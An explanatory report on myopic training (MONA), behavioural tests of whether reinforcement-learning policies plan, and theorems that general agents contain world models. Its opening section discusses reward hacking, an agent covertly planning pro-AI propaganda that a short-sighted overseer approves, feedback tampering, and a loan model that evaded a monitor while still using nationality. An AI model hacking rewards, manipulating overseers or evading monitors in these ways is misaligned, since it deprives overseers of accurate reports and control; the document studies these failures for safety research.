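Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training offers little extra safety. Suppose the overseer scores every action by its Q* value. The best choices for a myopic agent, which maximises this score one step at a time, are then the same as for an ordinary agent that maximises the return. To find those choices in an unfamiliar situation, both agents may have to predict the consequences of their actions. If training rewards the ordinary agent for far-sighted thinking, it also rewards the myopic agent for it.

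Ngo adds that the equivalence works in reverse. Let M(s, a) be any myopic score. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives a reward function for which M is the optimal long-run value:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

In the take/invest game, an overseer using Q* gives *invest* a score of 9 and *finish* a score of 10. The formula turns the score for *invest* into a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, its original reward. So in principle, a designer can get the same best behaviour from ordinary training.

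Defenders of myopic training accept that it does not necessarily produce myopic thinking. But they argue that people make mistakes when giving either reward or approval, and that small errors in approval usually do less harm. An overstated reward can add up over repeated steps and lead the agent to steer toward it from other states, as in the example of learning from fixed records. Overstated approval raises the score of one action and does not affect choices in other states.

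This reply assumes that the overseer's errors in approving different steps are unrelated, which Ngo doubts. To train a capable agent, the overseer has to predict where each step leads, and one mistaken prediction can raise its approval of every step towards that outcome. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished book. If the overseer finds the imagined propaganda persuasive, or foresees only that the book will sell, it approves the paragraph, and training reinforces the whole plan. Ngo argues that an overseer whose predictions are too vague to be misled in this way could not supervise a complicated project such as building a rocket.

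When Filan raised this argument, Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal under MONA but argued that training is unlikely to find it, because each preparatory step would have to earn more approval than honest work does, and preparations for a hack usually look strange. Filan answered that overseers are most at risk when they understand part of the plan. An overseer who doesn't see that a step leads to high reward has no reason to approve it, and one who sees the whole scheme will disapprove. But an overseer who foresees the good result without seeing how it comes about will approve. Lindner accepted this and expected such cases to be rare, though he named prediction markets, where traders bet on the outcome, as a plausible one. The loan variant is a small working example, because its approval was based on the decision being correct and didn't take into account how the summary had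 produced it.

Ngo concedes one difference between the methods. If an agent can overwrite its feedback at certain moments, ordinary training teaches it to seek out those moments, while myopic training does not. Ngo considers this unimportant because an agent would be unlikely to discover such tampering by accident. MONA's experiments weaken that objection for easier kinds of tampering, since agents given ordinary training discovered both the trivial tests and the blocked camera, but the researchers had built those environments so that agents could find the hacks.

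Neither side's argument establishes what happens inside the agent. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained only to predict the next piece of text can still write coherent paragraphs, and that a model may have long-term aims from earlier training that MONA does not remove. An agent trained on approval might make a far-sighted choice by predicting the consequences or by repeating judgements stored during training. An observer cannot tell which it does just from knowing that its training used γ = 0.

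### The performance cost

Myopic training makes the overseer, rather than the agent, predict what an action will lead to. If an agent sends an email, an overseer using ordinary training can give no reward at first and then a high or low one when the reply arrives. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email before anyone has answered it, and will sometimes reject a good idea because its benefit isn't obvious.

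Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who later judged it brilliant. An agent trained on human approval would have had difficulty learning it. Filan thinks this example overstates the loss, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some new opening moves found by Go programs also make sense to people about ten moves later, in a game that typically lasts 200.

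Lindner likewise expects MONA agents to surpass their overseers, because judging a proposal is easier than inventing one. Mathematically, the agent is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the expert whose values supply the approval. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's position estimates to measure how far it could surpass that amateur.

MONA's experiments do not measure well what the method gives up. In all three environments, the researchers deliberately made the reward differ from what they wanted, so MONA earned less measured reward but behaved better. Measuring the loss would also require a task in which the reward is right and the best strategy is hard for an overseer to recognise.

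A designer can recover some performance by letting the agent optimise over longer stretches. Lindner suggests choosing the longest stretch in which the agent could not do irreversible harm, for example by judging an hour of its work instead of a full day's. But a longer stretch can also make performance worse. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step chooses the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that counts two steps chooses the second path and gets −91, while one that counts all three chooses the first.

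In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and advised developers to try better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. The loan model, for example, kept its penalties near zero while still using nationality.

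## What behaviour shows that a policy plans rather than repeats what it learned?

An agent that keeps choosing *invest* over *take* beats a myopic agent, which shows that its policy is far-sighted but not that it plans when it acts. A trained Q-learning agent makes the same choice by comparing two stored values, 4 for *take* and 9 for *invest*. To detect planning, a researcher has to find or create situations in which planning and stored values lead to different actions.

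### Test states where the evaluations disagree

Many states are uninformative because every way of scoring the actions favours the same one. A researcher who can calculate the scores can pick out the states worth testing, where the highest-scoring action depends on whether the score is the immediate reward r, Q^β (the long-run value under the policy that produced the training data), or Q*.

Adding one action to the take/invest game makes all three differ. Suppose the agent can also choose *save*, which gives no points immediately but leads to a room where every action gives 6. If the training data came from random play, the scores are as follows, with the highest in each column in bold.

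| Action in S | r | Q^β | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *take* | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| *save* | 0 | **5.4** | 5.4 |
| *invest* | 0 | 2.25 | **9** |

When the choice is between taking, saving and investing, a myopic agent takes, an agent trained with one step of policy improvement over random play saves, and an agent with accurate Q* values invests. States where two actions have nearly equal values make poor tests, because a small error in the agent's estimates could reverse its choice. An agent that acts partly at random also needs to be tested in many states, since any single choice could be luck.

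Benchmark scores rarely show whether a policy plans or repeats what it learned. In 104 of the 155 tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues examined, one round of improvement on random play is enough for a perfect score, so success in those tasks does not show that an agent takes its own later skill into account. Even in the other 51, the total score combines a few informative decisions with many on which all the ways of evaluating actions agree.

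Computing exact Q* values requires a complete list of states, which is practical only in small tasks. In larger tasks, a researcher can build short puzzles with known answers. If the training data came from many sources, the researcher must also estimate β from the records.

Test states of this kind can rule out myopia and one-round improvement, but not a stored table, because Q-learning stores Q* itself.

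### Revaluation tests

A revaluation test changes a later reward or transition after training, which can show that an agent relies on stored values. Suppose *finish* now gives 2 points instead of 10. The researcher starts the agent in M several times, so that it discovers the new reward without choosing an action in S, and then returns it to S. Q* for *invest* has fallen to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a planner switches to *take*. A Q-learning agent has lowered its entry for *finish*, but its entry for *invest* is still 9, so it invests.

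Only the first choice in S is informative. If the Q-learning agent keeps learning at a rate of 0.5, investing once lowers the agent's entry for investing from 9 to 5.4, and investing again lowers it to 3.6. The agent then switches to *take* through further learning, without planning. A researcher can prevent this by turning learning off before the test.

Psychologists test whether an animal plans by making a reward unpleasant and then withholding it. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard experiment, in which an animal learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of food pellet. The experimenter makes one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with illness in another setting, then lets the animal press the levers without receiving any pellets. An animal that anticipates the outcome avoids the lever for the unpleasant flavour. The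 second lever is a control, since an animal that had only lost its appetite would press both less. Animals usually pass this test early in training, but after long practice they may keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want.

A test on the take/invest game needs a control too, because an agent might switch to *take* after any drop in the reward for *finish*. If that reward falls only to 8 points, *invest* is worth 7.2 and remains the better choice. A planner should switch only when the reward drops below about 4.44, where *invest* and *take* are worth the same.

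The agent also has to receive information about the new reward in a form it can use. A network with fixed weights can respond only to information in its current input or its memory of recent events. If neither contains the new reward, the network will fail the test even if it plans.

Passing the test doesn't show when the agent did the computation, since a Dyna-Q agent can pass by replaying its model between choices. To distinguish this from planning at the moment of choice, the researcher has to disable replay or leave no time for it.

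### Changed rewards and changed transitions

To test for planning, a researcher can change what an outcome is worth or which outcome a choice leads to. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that tests each change. People first learn two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the last two images of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting images, which they have not seen since the swap.

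Researchers traditionally took success at either version as a sign of planning with a world model. However, an agent can pass the reward version with a method called the successor representation, which stores how often it expects to visit each state in the future. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits the idea to Peter Dayan. For a policy π, the stored quantity is

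visits(s, s′) = E[ 1(s₀ = s′) + γ·1(s₁ = s′) + γ²·1(s₂ = s′) + … ]

Here 1(s₂ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ after two steps, and 0 otherwise. If R(s′) is the expected reward in state s′, the value of state s is

value(s) = sum over s′ of visits(s, s′) · R(s′)

Because the agent stores visits separately from rewards, it can revalue every earlier state as soon as it learns a new reward. In the take/invest game, it stores 0.9 as the number of visits to M after investing. When *finish* drops to 2 points, the agent multiplies 0.9 by 2, gets 1.8 and switches to *take*, without simulating any sequence of events.

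The method fails when the transitions change. Suppose room A leads to B and then to a gold room worth 10 points, while C leads to D and then to a bronze room worth 1. At γ = 0.9, starting in A is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and starting in C is worth 0.81. The agent then starts only in B and D, and finds either that the gold and bronze rooms have swapped rewards or that B now leads to the bronze room and D to the gold room. Either change makes C the better place to start.

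| Change | Stored values: A, C | Successor representation: A, C | Planner: A, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards swapped | 8.1, 0.81 | 0.81, 8.1 | 0.81, 8.1 |
| Transitions swapped | 8.1, 0.81 | 8.1, 0.81 | 0.81, 8.1 |

After the transition change, the agent with the successor representation has corrected its predictions for B and D. Its predictions for A and C are out of date because it has not started from either room, so it still predicts that A leads to gold.

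Some reward changes cause the same problem. Suppose B has a second door, which the agent never used because it led to a silver room that was always empty. If the reward in the gold room drops to 0 and the reward in the silver room rises to 20, starting in A is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. But the stored visits for A come from the old policy and include none to the silver room, so the agent values A at 0 and chooses C.

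In two experiments, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions (*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*). People may therefore store some predictions about future events instead of working everything out when they choose.

A planner that learns rewards faster than transitions could produce the same difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the example with rooms, this planner would switch to C after seeing each changed reward once. After seeing each changed transition once, it would still estimate a 70% chance that B leads to gold, and would choose A. After seeing them a second time, it would lower that estimate to 49% and switch to C. Showing the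 changed transitions repeatedly therefore distinguishes this planner from an agent that relies on old successor predictions for A and C, which would never switch.

### Agents with world models can fail too

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) adapts revaluation into a test for reinforcement learning algorithms, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The test measures how quickly an agent adapts after a reward changes in one small area. Researchers often credit a world model when an agent learns a single task quickly, but better exploration or generalisation can also speed up learning.

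*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) presents the revised version, in which the agent first learns that one goal gives 4 points and another gives 2. The 4-point reward then falls to 1. The agent discovers this while training only in a zone around that goal, and leaving the zone ends the episode. Wan and colleagues then test whether the agent heads for the other goal when it starts outside the zone. Finally, the agent trains in the whole environment again, which shows whether it can learn the new task at all.

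Three simple agents each learned a world model and did about equally well before the change, but only one adapted to it. That agent updated the values of randomly selected states, so what it learned about the change could affect the values of states it was not visiting. An agent that updated only its current state failed, even though it looked one step ahead whenever it chose an action. The third agent also failed, because its model predicted two steps at a time and those predictions assumed that it would keep following its old policy.

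PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents with neural network world models, also adapted poorly in a simulated robot-arm task. An earlier study found the same for MuZero, which searches with a learned model. Failing a revaluation test is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no world model, or even that it does not plan. A search that looks a few steps ahead and then relies on stored values can miss a change beyond those steps. A researcher can estimate how far the search extends by varying the distance between the choice and the changed reward.

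### The two-step task

A revaluation test usually gives one informative choice per change. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that gives many informative choices. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, here called left and right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a blue one, but 30% of the time each leads to the other colour. The person then chooses between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

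Trials with a rare transition distinguish planning from repeating a rewarded action. Suppose a person values both screens at 0.5, chooses left, reaches blue (which happens only 30% of the time after left) and wins. With a learning rate of 0.4, the win raises the value of blue to 0.7. A planner then values left at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 and right at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64, so it switches to right, which usually leads to blue. A simple model-free learner credits the win to the action it took, so left rises to 0.7, right stays at 0.5, and the learner chooses left again.

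| Last trial | Simple model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | repeat | repeat |
| Usual transition, no win | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, win | repeat | switch |
| Rare transition, no win | switch | repeat |

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each and found a mixture of the two patterns. A win made people more likely to repeat their choice overall, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been rare. When the researchers fitted a model that combined both kinds of values, the typical person gave 39% of the weight to planning and 61% to model-free learning.

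The same analysis can make an artificial network look like a planner. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) used a model-free algorithm to train a network with memory on many episodes of a similar task. The network then showed the planner's pattern even with its weights frozen, although the paper notes that other interpretations are possible. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) tested GPT-3 with written descriptions of the task and concluded that it used a deliberate, model-based strategy.

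### How model-free learners imitate planners

Akam and colleagues show why this conclusion can be wrong. A learner may divide the task into different states from the ones the experimenter had in mind. Their "reward-as-cue" agent treats the result of the last trial as part of its current state and learns four fixed responses:

- After winning on green, choose left.
- After winning on blue, choose right.
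- After losing on green, choose right.
- After losing on blue, choose left.

If this agent chooses left, reaches blue by a rare transition and wins, it next chooses right, as a planner would. It matches the planner's column in every row without considering where either action leads. It can learn these responses by model-free learning, because a win on blue predicts that right will be the better choice.

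Analysing more past trials can distinguish this agent from a planner, because it responds only to the latest trial, whereas a planner's values also reflect earlier ones. A second agent that resembles a planner, the "latent-state" agent, is harder to detect. It uses all its recent wins and losses to estimate which screen is currently more rewarding, then applies a fixed rule such as "if blue is better, choose right". Akam and colleagues could distinguish it from a planner only by fitting models of both agents to the choices. They used ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, far more data than most experiments provide. They also acknowledge that the agent's estimate is a kind of world model, though it does not predict which state follows an action.

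The original task gives learners little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning did not improve accuracy. When Akam and colleagues made the better screen easier to identify and reach, the planner won 64.9% of the time and the simple learner 59.4%. But the latent-state agent, which only imitates planning, did about as well as the planner on this version. The simple learner also showed part of the planner's pattern under the usual analysis, because its values before a trial were correlated with the trial's outcome. A correction to the analysis removed this effect.

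These findings do not overturn the original result, because Daw and colleagues' participants had only about 200 trials, probably too few to discover the shortcuts. The concern is greater for heavily trained animals and for networks trained on thousands of episodes. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, the transitions never changed during training, so fixed responses of this kind would have worked.

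Failing the two-step task is also weak evidence that an agent doesn't plan. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of model-based planning on the task in people with brain damage or in healthy controls. But in the board game Four-in-a-Row, one group of patients searched less far ahead than the others.

Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transitions, so that left leads mostly to blue. After a win on blue, right is then no longer always the better choice, and a planner that tracks the transitions can adjust more easily than an agent with fixed responses. This test works only if the agent has not trained on such reversals. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) trained networks on 16,000 episodes of a version with changing transitions, with an extra input indicating which transitions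 were in force. A network trained this way could learn a separate set of responses for each set of transitions.

### More time before acting

Planning takes computation, so a planner may choose better if it has more time. A finished Q-table gives the same answer however long the agent waits. In the take/invest game, a planner that has searched only as far as the immediate rewards chooses *take*, but if it has time to search one more step, it finds the 10 points and chooses *invest*.

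In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether trained networks with memory perform better when they can compute for longer before acting. They made a network's first few actions have no effect, so it processed the same scene several times before its first real move. The network received no new information during these steps, so any improvement had to come from the extra computation. In the puzzle game Sokoban, up to ten such steps raised some networks' success rates by about 5%, while a simpler network with memory showed no similar gain.

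If a network improves when given more time to compute, it had not finished computing its answer, but it could also improve by gradually correcting a single intended route. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans and selects the one with the best predicted outcome. More time can help with either.

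The waiting period might also help for reasons unrelated to planning. For example, the network's memory may need a few steps to settle after a reset. A researcher can check this by showing the network a blank or unrelated scene for the same number of steps. If the network uses the wait to plan, its performance should improve more when it sees the actual scene. The improvement should also be larger when the right first move depends on consequences many steps later.

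A network that does not improve with more time may still plan, because it may complete a fixed amount of search within each step or its stored policy may already be right. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) explains that planning at the moment of choice helps most when the stored policy is poor and the agent's model of the transitions is accurate. A revaluation test creates these conditions by making a good stored policy out of date while leaving most of the world unchanged. Combining the two tests gives a more specific prediction, that a planning agent should repeat its old choice when it has little time and switch to the new best one when it has more.

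### Networks trained on many variants

A network trained on many versions of a task may pass all these tests by generalising. Suppose it trains on thousands of take/invest games in which *finish* gives between 0 and 20 points and the screen shows the amount. The network can learn to invest whenever that amount is above 4.44. It will then respond correctly when the reward changes, even to an amount it never saw in training, without predicting that *invest* leads to M.

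A simple learned rule could produce behaviour that looks like planning to gather information, as in an experiment in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. On each of five turns, a network chose one of 11 options. One of the first ten gave 5 points and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and its reward identified the best option, so a reward of 0.2 meant that option 2 was best. The network learned to choose the eleventh option first, although it gave 0.55 points on average and a random choice among the others gave 1.4. It could then collect 5 points on each remaining turn. The informative option was the same in every game, so the network could have learned a fixed first move and a rule for reading the result.

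A researcher can expose such a rule by changing something that training kept constant. In the take/invest example, suppose *take* drops to 1 point and *finish* gives 2. Investing is now worth 1.8, so a planner invests, but the rule based on 4.44 still favours *take*. In the game with 11 options, the researcher could make a different option the informative one. *Learning to reinforcement learn* found that some of its networks depended on regularities in their training. Those trained on pairs of options with linked chances of reward did worse when the chances were independent.

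The agent must have a fair chance to learn what has changed, because even a planner will fail if it does not know that the informative option has moved. A better test therefore teaches each change separately and then presents a choice that depends on both. For example, the agent could learn in one setting that a door has moved and in another that a prize has lost its value, and then face its first choice that requires both facts.

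Success in new layouts does not by itself show that a policy plans. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained networks with memory to find food and water and avoid predators, then tested them with frozen weights in newly generated arenas. The agents explored widely at first and later returned by direct routes to places where they had found food, preferring those where they had eaten less often. This behaviour requires memory, and the researchers call it "planning-like", but a general rule such as "return to a little-used food source" could also produce it. A more informative test would block the direct route when the agent had already seen each part of a detour but had never travelled the parts in that order.

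No finite set of tests can rule out every stored rule, because some rule will always give the same answers as a planner. But good choices on unfamiliar combinations of rewards make a lookup table implausible. If each of ten rewards can take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations, and a million training games cover at most 0.01% of them. A network that chooses well on the rest must be generalising, either by computing possible futures or by using a compact rule that gives the same choices.

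Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour, and question whether a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly should be excluded. Under their definition, passing enough behavioural tests is sufficient to count as planning. If planning instead means computing possible futures and comparing them, behaviour is only indirect evidence of it.

### A procedure for testing a given policy

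1. List what varied during training, what stayed constant, and what information the agent has when it chooses.
2. Calculate the best action by r, Q^β and Q*, and test the agent in states where these clearly disagree. If it does not follow Q* there, later failures will be hard to interpret.
3. Turn off learning and replay. Change a later reward, give the agent that information without letting it practise the earlier choice, and record its first decision. Include a smaller change that should not alter the decision.
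4. Change a later transition in the same way, and show the change several times in case the agent learns transitions slowly.
5. Move the changes further from the choice, and combine changes that never occurred together in training.
6. Repeat the tests with less and more time before the first action, using an unrelated scene as a control.
7. Run everything on rival agents with the same training experience, including a stored-value agent, a successor-representation agent and an agent with fixed responses to recent events. Count a result as evidence of planning only if these rivals fail where the policy succeeds.

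## Must an agent that reaches distant goals contain a model of its world?

An agent can reach one distant goal by looking up stored values, as a trained Q-learning agent does. Reaching many different goals is harder, because values learned for one goal may be useless for the next. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough on a wide range of many-step goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct how its environment behaves. This result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour does not need internal models, because an agent can respond directly to the world it senses.

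### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to a Markov decision process without a reward function. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other.

The agent receives a goal instead of rewards. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal and the history so far, and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order, and the goal depth n is the number of subgoals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a specific series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

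The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

### The bound on the recovered probabilities

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n above 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ whose error is limited by

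|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the limit is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. A higher failure rate raises the limit, but greater depth can offset the increase. At δ = 0.75, the limit is 0.2 at depth 51 and 0.1 at depth 201.

The bound is weak for rare events. For P = 0.01 and δ = 0, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the event's probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

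Applying the procedure to every transition gives a world model. A planner could chain these one-step predictions together to simulate any course of action.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to recover this number from an agent's policy. The researcher gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left, then press the button on ten occasions and have the door open at most k times.
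- Turn right, then press the button on ten occasions and have the door open more than k times.

The agent cannot achieve both, and it cannot influence how often the door opens. Its first move commits it to one alternative, and an optimal agent picks the more likely one.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
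| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The researcher raises k until the agent switches from right to left. Here it switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. An imperfect agent may choose the less likely alternative when the two chances are close. With δ = 0.5, it could first turn left only at k = 6, 7 or 8.

More presses give a finer estimate. Each press adds two subgoals, one for returning to press the button and one for the result, so N presses need a depth of 2N + 1. Depth 51 corresponds to 25 presses and depth 201 to 100. With δ = 0, the theorem's limit equals one standard deviation of the share of presses that open the door, so it shrinks with the square root of the depth.

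The researcher needs only the agent's first move and doesn't have to let it carry out the goal. However, the researcher must have some other reason to believe that the agent is competent. The same procedure would also produce numbers for an agent that picked its first moves arbitrarily, but those numbers would not be evidence about the door.

### Why a myopic policy reveals so little

At n = 1 the formula gives no limit, which could mean either that myopic agents need no world model or that the proof is too weak to show that they do. Richens and colleagues settle this with a second theorem about an agent that is optimal for every goal that must be met in the next state, with no assumption about longer goals. They prove that any single transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1, even if the agent's policy is known.

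The proof uses environments in which every action has the same transition probabilities. Suppose two buttons each open a door 10% of the time in one building and 90% of the time in another. An agent that always presses the left button is optimal in both buildings, so a researcher cannot tell from its choices which building it is in. When actions do differ, a researcher can learn from an optimal myopic policy that one action is at least as likely as another to produce some result, but not how likely either is. Deeper goals reveal more because the researcher can use them to compare a transition's probability with a chosen threshold, instead of with the probability for another action.

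A myopic agent may still have a world model, but it does not need an accurate one. Whether either theorem applies to an agent depends on what the agent can achieve, not on how it was trained. The first theorem would apply to an agent trained with γ = 0 on an overseer's approval, as in MONA, if it succeeded on enough deep goals.

### Extracting a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random play, using ten agents for each amount.

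The test used simpler goals, which made the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the door, the probability of ten openings in a row is 2.8%, and that of three failures in a row is 2.7%. An optimal agent therefore prefers two failures to ten openings, but ten openings to three failures. The procedure estimates P at about 0.72 from that switch.

The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

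| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing goal depth beyond about 50 barely reduced the error, while more training continued to reduce it. This is probably because each agent built a world model from its experience and calculated its choices from that model. Deeper goals recover the agent's own estimates more exactly, including the mistakes in them. The experiment therefore shows that a researcher can recover a model from choices alone, but it doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

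Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The extraction still worked because their average failure rate was low.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

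For agents that act partly at random, the failure rate must be below 1/2. An agent that tossed a fair coin to choose between the alternatives would pick the likelier one half the time. That alone keeps its failure rate at or below 1/2, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that rate, the error after N attempts is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, this gives about 0.18 at depth 51 and 0.07 at depth 201, compared with 0.10 and 0.05 in the original theorem.

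The same limit holds when the agent cannot see the full state, even if all states look identical to it. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and attributes it to how the goals are defined. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that moves randomly will eventually press the button often enough, perhaps without noticing. It needs to know P only for its first move. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that could not tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing P. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

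The test goals therefore require little foresight. The agent must judge which of two results is more likely, but it doesn't have to find a route or take one step to set up another. A depth of 201 here means 100 repetitions of the same event rather than a plan with 201 distinct steps.

Cifuentes also proves that goals with only two alternatives, each a single fixed sequence, are enough. For an optimal agent that never acts at random, the error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

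Other work on hidden states recovers something different. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that episodes can restart, and they recover a model of what the agent will observe. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that a successful agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for different predictions. Nayebi also points out that success does not generally reveal the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. This limit is compatible with Cifuentes's result, because Nayebi's tests refer to observations and Cifuentes's goals refer to the true states.

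### Is any agent competent enough?

The theorem's guarantee depends on the agent's worst result, so poor performance on a single goal can make the guarantee useless. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the theorem's premise unrealistic. The paper proves that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent that never acts at random and chooses only from the current state and the goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, because errors compound, an agent that does 99% as well as the best policy on each subgoal does only 37% as well over 100 subgoals and less than 1% as well over 500. In practice, greater depth may therefore not make up for a high failure rate.

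Lu and colleagues propose testing each transition separately. An agent that shops online might know exactly how a checkout form responds but be wrong about pages it never uses. With 25 trials, a failure rate of 10% and P = 0.5, the error for a transition that passes their test is at most about 0.055. The test requires a reference value for the true probability, so it can check an agent's knowledge but cannot be used to explore an unknown environment. They prove that, for transitions that don't pass, a model fitted to the agent's behaviour can explain its choices and still be wrong about the world.

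The original paper partly answers this objection. Its proof assumes competence only on a small set of either-or goals for each transition, and its experiment succeeded with agents that failed some goals completely. Nayebi goes further by replacing the worst-case failure rate with an average over the test goals, and still bounds the average error. However, part of that bound is proportional to the average failure rate and does not shrink as goals get longer, so testing on longer goals cannot prove that an agent that fails often has an accurate model.

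### Agents trained for one goal

The theorem does not cover an agent that learns to maximise a single reward, the usual case in reinforcement learning. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the theorem's goals unnatural and calculate how much an observer can learn about the environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward. The observer initially considers all transition probabilities equally plausible and is then told which policy is optimal. With S states and A actions, the observer gains exactly S · log₂(A) bits of information, for any reward that is not the same in every state.

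The number comes from counting policies. There are A^S ways to assign one action to each state, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the optimal policy provides about 46 bits of information about the environment. Describing that environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy leaves most of it unknown. The number of bits is the same at any discount factor above 0, so it does not measure how far ahead an agent looks.

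A trained policy for the take/invest game contains even less. It specifies one of two actions in S and one of four in M, which takes at most 3 bits.

### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This claim concerns what a successful policy contains, so it does not rule out producing one through model-free training. They also state that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, about agents that adapt to changes in their environment, similarly leaves open how the agent represents the model, or whether it does so at all.

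A lookup table could pass the extraction test. The 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 25 attempts, each transition has 26 thresholds, so a table of 52,000 first moves would cover every question from a given starting state. After its first move, the agent could wander at random, as in Cifuentes's proof, and take the tested action whenever it reached the right state. A researcher could recover an accurate world model from this agent, although it never predicts anything when it acts.

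A table covering every possible goal would be implausibly large, as with unfamiliar combinations of rewards, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. But the theorem does not establish that a successful agent uses an internal model rather than such a table, because its proof relies only on the small set of test goals.

The procedure can also miss a model that an agent has. An agent may predict accurately but plan so badly that it fails too many goals for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues note that researchers may still find the model by examining the network's internal activity.

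## What have researchers found inside networks that seem to plan?

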